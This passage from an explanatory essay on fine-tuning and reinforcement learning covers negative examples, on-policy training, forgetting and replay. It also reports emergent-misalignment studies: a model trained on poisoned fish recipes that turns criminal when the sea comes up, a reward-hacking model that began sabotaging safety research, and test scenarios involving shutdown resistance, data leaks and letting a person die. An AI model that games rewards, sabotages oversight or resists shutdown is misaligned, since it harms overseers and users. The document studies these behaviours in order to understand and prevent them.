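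Fine-tuning also affects the answers to some questions more than others. Zhang and colleagues used the activations that each question produced before fine-tuning to predict how harmless the answers would be afterwards. Their predictions explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions. A developer can therefore predict some of the spread, but only after measuring it on similar questions. These studies mostly concern bad traits, and it is unknown whether approved conduct spreads in the same way.

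### Too narrow and too broad at once

How far a behaviour spreads depends on which feature of the situation changes, so the same model can generalise both too little and too much. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Mentioning the maritime industry in the question about making a quick buck raised the rate from zero to 4.3 per cent. Evans gives stealing cargo from ships as an example of such an answer.

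This model misbehaved when prompts mentioned the sea, but its misconduct extended from poisoned food to other crimes. Training on harmless recipes had taught it to behave well in other contexts, but no example had limited the kind of harm it did when the sea came up. A test that never mentions the sea would not detect this misconduct.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar split in more realistic training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earned a high score. The model learned to cheat, and according to Jagadeesh and colleagues, it also began to sabotage safety research at about the same point in training, although the training had never rewarded sabotage.

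MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model safety training using ordinary chats. Afterwards it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when carrying out tasks with tools as an agent. The model had generalised cheating too broadly, from gaming a score to sabotage, and good conduct too narrowly, since it depended on the chat format. Both behaviours came partly from reinforcement learning, so the case doesn't test demonstrations alone. But it matches the explanation Kutasov and colleagues gave for the Claude 4 models' misbehaviour.

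## Adding negative examples and the learner's own attempts

Reinforcement learning (RL) differs from training on demonstrations in three ways: the learner sees wrong answers, receives scores, and trains on its own answers. Many experiments change all three at once, which makes it hard to tell which one matters.

Suppose the shop's model drafts replies to a customer whose parcel is late, and the manager scores them. A draft marked as wrong shows the model what to avoid. Scores can also show that an apology and a thank-you are equally good, whereas a demonstration shows only one of them. Because the model wrote the drafts, the manager's feedback covers replies it tends to write.

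Developers can also make these changes separately. In **rejection sampling**, a model answers each question several times, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. Those answers are **on-policy**, meaning that the model being trained produced them, but they are still all positive examples. DAgger, the method for correcting robots, trains the learner on situations it got into itself, paired with the actions an expert would take in them.

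### What a negative update does

Suppose the model opens its reply about the late parcel with an apology half the time, with thanks 20 per cent of the time, and by blaming the customer 30 per cent of the time. A negative update reverses the step that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would take. It lowers the logit of the wrong opening *k* and raises the others:

$$\Delta z_k = -\eta\,w\,(1-p_k), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\,w\,p_i \quad (i \neq k).$$

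Here *η* is the step size and *w* is a weight. If the wrong opening comes from a fixed list of bad examples, *w* is 1 at every step. If the model trains on its own drafts, it is penalised only when it writes that opening, so *w* equals *p*ₖ on average. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derive the update with weight *p*ₖ in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. The table shows both versions with *η* = 1.

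| Opening | Before | Fixed bad example, one step | Fixed bad example, five steps | Own drafts, five average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 50% | 68% | 98.4% | 70% |
| Thanks | 20% | 20% | 1.6% | 19% |
| Blame | 30% | 12% | 0.01% | 11% |

Most of the freed probability goes to the apology, because it was already the most likely alternative. With a fixed bad example, the updates stay large even after the bad opening has almost disappeared. By the third step the model blames the customer only 0.6 per cent of the time, but two more steps cut the probability of thanks from 8.6 to 1.6 per cent, although no example marked thanks as bad. The logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, so this kind of training has no natural stopping point. In a real network, such updates also change shared parameters, which can make unrelated text worse. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's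 Razor*, tried a plain penalty on the likelihood of wrong answers and dropped it because training was unstable.

When the model trains on its own drafts, the penalty on a mistake fades as the mistake becomes rare. Zhu and colleagues point out that the factor 1 − *p*ₖ also keeps the penalty from damaging ordinary language. A wrong solution contains many correct words, and if the model gave one of them a probability of 99 per cent, the penalty barely changes that probability.

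### Learning only from mistakes

Zhu and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from its correct attempts and another only from its wrong ones. The researchers then gave each model up to 256 attempts at every test problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt was right.

Results at one attempt and at many can differ greatly. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, 256 attempts will include a correct one about 92 per cent of the time. If training cuts that chance to 0.01 per cent, 256 attempts will include a correct one only about 2.5 per cent of the time, though accuracy at one attempt hardly changes. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH, which resembles the training problems, and on AIME 2025, a harder competition.

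| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct attempts at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Learning only from correct attempts made the model's first attempt more accurate but narrowed its range of solutions. On MATH, it did worse than the untrained model when both had four or more attempts. It was trained on its own answers, so copying someone else's style didn't cause the narrowing. The model that learned only from mistakes improved about as much on the first attempt and kept its variety. The AIME scores of 53.3 and 50.0 differ by one problem out of 30, so the MATH results are firmer evidence.

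Penalising mistakes works only if the model already gives some probability to good answers. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Penalising its mistakes raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0 per cent at one attempt, close to the 94.5 per cent it scores with that mode on. Learning from correct attempts didn't improve it. Because the model already had the skill and all of these tests were in mathematics, the experiments don't show whether penalising mistakes would help a model learn something new or behave well on other subjects.

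### How far good answers go

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that positive-only training can nearly match RL in first-attempt accuracy. They repeatedly had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer mathematics problems and trained it on its correct answers. Its average score on three tests rose from 23.6 to 52.3 per cent. A version that also limited the size of each update reached 56.1 per cent, against 56.3 for the RL method GRPO. On Llama-3.2-3B, the same two methods scored 27.6 and 28.4 per cent. Positive-only training improved faster at first, but the model's answers soon became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

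Wu and colleagues report that their reweighted loss, which also uses only correct answers, matched or beat GRPO and PPO on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, added wrong answers to a similar positive-only method. In **negative-aware fine-tuning**, the aim is to turn the old model into one that gives only its correct answers, in the same proportions as before. In the shop example, 70 per cent of the drafts are acceptable, so the target is an apology 71 per cent of the time and thanks 29 per cent of the time. Accepted drafts alone can lead a model there. To use the rejected ones as well, let *π* be the old model, *π*⁺ the model in training and *r* the share of drafts that are correct. The old model's drafts are a mixture of right and wrong ones, so the distribution of the wrong ones should be

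$$\pi^-(y) = \frac{\pi(y) - r\,\pi^+(y)}{1-r}.$$

Training raises the probability of rejected drafts under *π*⁻, which lowers their probability under *π*⁺. For the blaming opening, *π*⁻ is (0.3 − 0.7*π*⁺)/0.3. This reaches its maximum of 1 when *π*⁺ is zero, so the penalty stops there. Huayu Chen and colleagues still had to cap the penalty, because punishing wrong answers too heavily lowered overall accuracy.

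They compared the methods on six mathematics tests. The last column shows DAPO, an RL method related to GRPO.

| Model | Before training | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.6 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.6 | 52.8 | 59.2 | 59.9 |

Correct answers accounted for about four fifths of the improvement in both models. Wrong answers accounted for the rest, and the gap between training with and without them was larger in the larger model. Huayu Chen and colleagues also prove that, with suitable weights, their method and GRPO make identical updates when every update uses fresh answers. Whether the training is called supervised or reinforcement learning therefore matters less here than which answers the model sees and whether it uses the wrong ones. How much the wrong answers help depends on the positive-only method used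 for comparison, since Xiong and colleagues' improved version nearly closed the gap.

### What failed attempts contain

Failed attempts can also contain steps worth copying. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Base to imitate 19,000 worked solutions with wrong final answers, as if they were correct. The resulting model beat the standard instruction-tuned version by 31.67 percentage points on AIME 2024. Training on the same number of correct solutions gave results only 5 to 10 per cent better. The wrong solutions often included useful steps, such as checking earlier work and trying another approach. This fits Hou and colleagues' finding that adding wrong attempts to the fine-tuning data brought SFT level with RL.

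A penalty on the final answer makes the good steps in a wrong attempt less likely, along with the bad ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that such coarse penalties may explain why plain RL with scores of +1 and −1 did worse on Llama-3.2-3B than training on correct answers alone (24.2 against 27.6 per cent).

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes several ways to use failures more selectively. A stronger model can correct a failed attempt, turning it into a positive example, or the developer can mark it as a failure so that the learner doesn't mistake it for a good one. The paper's own method trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, because these teach more than obviously wrong ones.

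Robots can reuse failures too. Liu and colleagues relabelled pieces of failed attempts as correct demonstrations of other instructions, which works because a movement that fails at one task may be exactly right for another. Relabelling doesn't help when a failure has no other use, such as a reply that insults a shop's customer.

### Why a model's own answers protect old skills

Training on a new task can make a model worse at things it could already do, which researchers call **catastrophic forgetting**. Shenfeld and colleagues compared RL and SFT on this problem. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model, OpenVLA, on picking up a can in a simulator. For each method they trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare forgetting at the same level of success on the new task. RL left performance on older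 tasks almost unchanged, while SFT improved performance on the new task but clearly reduced it on the old ones.

They then tested whether penalties or on-policy data explain the difference, using the science questions and four training methods.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, refreshed during training | Old skills mostly kept | Old skills mostly kept |
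| Elsewhere | More forgetting | More forgetting |

Adding wrong answers made little difference, but using the model's own answers mattered. This contradicts an earlier claim by Lai and colleagues (2025) that negative examples are what protect old skills in RL.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the result by how far training moves the model. In the shop example, the model could stop blaming customers by always apologising, by always thanking them, or by dropping the blame and keeping the other two openings in proportion. They measure the distance between a new policy *π* and the original *π*₀ with the KL divergence:

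$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

This is 0.36 if the model keeps the proportions, 0.69 if it always apologises and 1.61 if it always says thanks. They prove that on-policy RL finds the closest policy that earns full marks, under simplifying assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy. Training on demonstrations instead moves the model towards whatever the demonstrator happened to write, even if that was always thanks.

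To check the link with forgetting, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a right answer for an even number. The KL divergence from the original model to the new one, measured on the digits, explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The divergence in the reverse direction predicted forgetting slightly less well. The size of the parameter changes explained at most 58 per cent of the variation. In language models, the KL divergence explained 71 per cent.

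SFT caused less forgetting than RL when Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network on the correct labels closest to its original answers. It caused the same amount as RL when they used the outputs of an RL-trained network. Training on demonstrations therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL, although the closest correct answers are much harder to find for text than when the only possible answers are ten digits.

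Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that a model forgets less when it trains on its own recent answers than on older ones. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Models trained on correct answers they had written before training began forgot more than models trained with RL, for a similar improvement. A learning rate ten times lower reduced the forgetting, but the models then learned less of the new task. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting, and takes less compute than generating them at every step.

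Howard Chen and colleagues also simulated a case where RL causes more forgetting than SFT, using bell curves to represent old and new behaviour. When the model consisted of a single curve, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old behaviour after learning the new one with SFT, and 0.70 with RL. When the model had a separate curve for each behaviour, it lost 0.12 with SFT and almost nothing with RL. RL's advantage may therefore depend on whether a model can change one behaviour without changing the other.

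*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar model with an old and a new behaviour, in which the old one has a share *β* of the probability. If every training example shows the new behaviour, each example's probability contains the factor 1 − *β*, so the best fit sets *β* to zero. If a share *λ* of the examples shows the old behaviour and the two behaviours don't overlap, the best fit is *β* = *λ*. Replay, which Zhao and colleagues used to keep goblins out of responses to other prompts, supplies examples of the old behaviour. RL also keeps the old behaviour here, but partly because the analysis assumes that RL's target includes it.

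*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) presents the strongest challenge to the distance explanation. It traced the parts of the network responsible for older tasks and found that RL preserved more of them, and more of the older skills, than SFT did, even though RL moved the model's outputs further from the original's. Predicting retention from KL divergence would therefore have wrongly favoured SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a larger divergence should disrupt old skills, and they tested only moderately sized models.

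### Strong traits from another model's answers

Demonstrations from another model involve a trade-off. In their experiments on animal welfare and resistance to shutdown, de la Fuente and Conmy had different models rewrite GPT-4.1's answers with fuller reasons. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the rewrites and tested it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which it had scored about 73 to 74 per cent before training.

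With rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, the score fell to between 57 and 60 per cent. With the student's own rewrites, it was 67 per cent for animal welfare and 69 per cent for resistance to shutdown. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the same family, did about as well. The loss seems to depend on how unfamiliar the writing is to the student, since a more capable teacher didn't necessarily cause a larger loss. But GPT-4.1's rewrites produced both traits more strongly than the student's own. De la Fuente and Conmy found no clear difference on a general-knowledge test, so the loss doesn't apply to every skill.

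They then tried replay with the data that Li and colleagues had used to reduce misconduct in Qwen3-32B, combining 9,963 approved answers by Claude Opus with 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated requests. Misconduct is the average rate at which the model leaked company data or let a person die in the test scenarios.

| Training | GPQA | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | about 40–46% |
| Claude's answers only | 48% | 2–3% |
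| Qwen writes the approved answers itself | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's answers, then Qwen's unrelated answers | 71% | 41% |
| Both mixed from the start | 69% | 4% |

Mixing in Qwen's answers from the start kept nearly all of the original GPQA score and most of the improvement in conduct. Adding them afterwards restored the score but erased the good conduct, probably because, as in the calculation for two behaviours, a final stage with only old-style answers does nothing to maintain the new style. When Sonnet answered the same unrelated requests instead of Qwen, GPQA fell to 39 per cent, so the benefit didn't come from the variety of requests alone.

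The mixed result is an average of three training runs, but some of the other rows come from single runs or separate test sessions, so small differences between rows mean little. The GPQA score fell partly because the model failed to answer some questions. In one version, the model trained only on Claude's answers gave a readable final answer to 71 per cent of the questions, against 98 per cent before training and 96 per cent with replay. De la Fuente and Conmy didn't check whether the model still reasons well about requests that resemble the misconduct training, where replay might help less.

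### Mistakes that nobody marked

A penalty makes one response less likely, and the freed probability goes mostly to the responses that were already most likely. If the most likely opening in the shop example had been another insult instead of an apology, one training step against blaming the customer would have raised that insult's probability from 50 to 68 per cent. The manager would then have to mark each new insult wrong in turn, just as Yudkowsky's burrito designer would have to rule out poisons one at a time. Xiong and colleagues found that questions on which every attempt failed could seriously harm training, perhaps because each penalty pushed the model away from one wrong answer without pointing it towards a right one.

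Written prohibitions can also be unreliable. De la Fuente and Conmy told six open models when to put their answers in a box. Instructions to use boxes for certain subjects worked in all six. Instructions to leave boxes out worked less consistently, and some models still boxed their mathematics answers when told not to. These instructions were given in a prompt, so the test doesn't show how a model would respond to training on prohibitions.

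A negative example is most useful when it is almost acceptable. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found a phase of training in which one more negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as one more positive example, and near misses mattered most. For example, the shop could mark an apology as wrong when the customer had written to praise her new shoes. This would be evidence against both the rule "apologise to everybody" and the rule "apologise when a message contains the word 'shoes'". Marking a page of gibberish as wrong would change little, because the model would not have sent it anyway.

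The time needed to judge outputs depends on whether a program or a person judges them. Zhu and colleagues needed 60,000 judgements for each pass through their training problems. A program can check that many mathematics answers quickly, but a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 500 hours. Karbasi and colleagues' theorem that negative examples make errors detectable requires even more labelling, because it assumes a label for every possible output.

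Judging more drafts about shoe refunds doesn't add new situations, whereas approved replies to ten other kinds of complaint would add ten. The shop could let the model draft replies to a wide range of messages, pick out the bad ones, and have a considerate member of staff write good replies to those messages. The data would still be positive-only, but it would target the model's own mistakes. Because staff would write in a different style from the model, the shop should also mix in the model's own good answers from the start.
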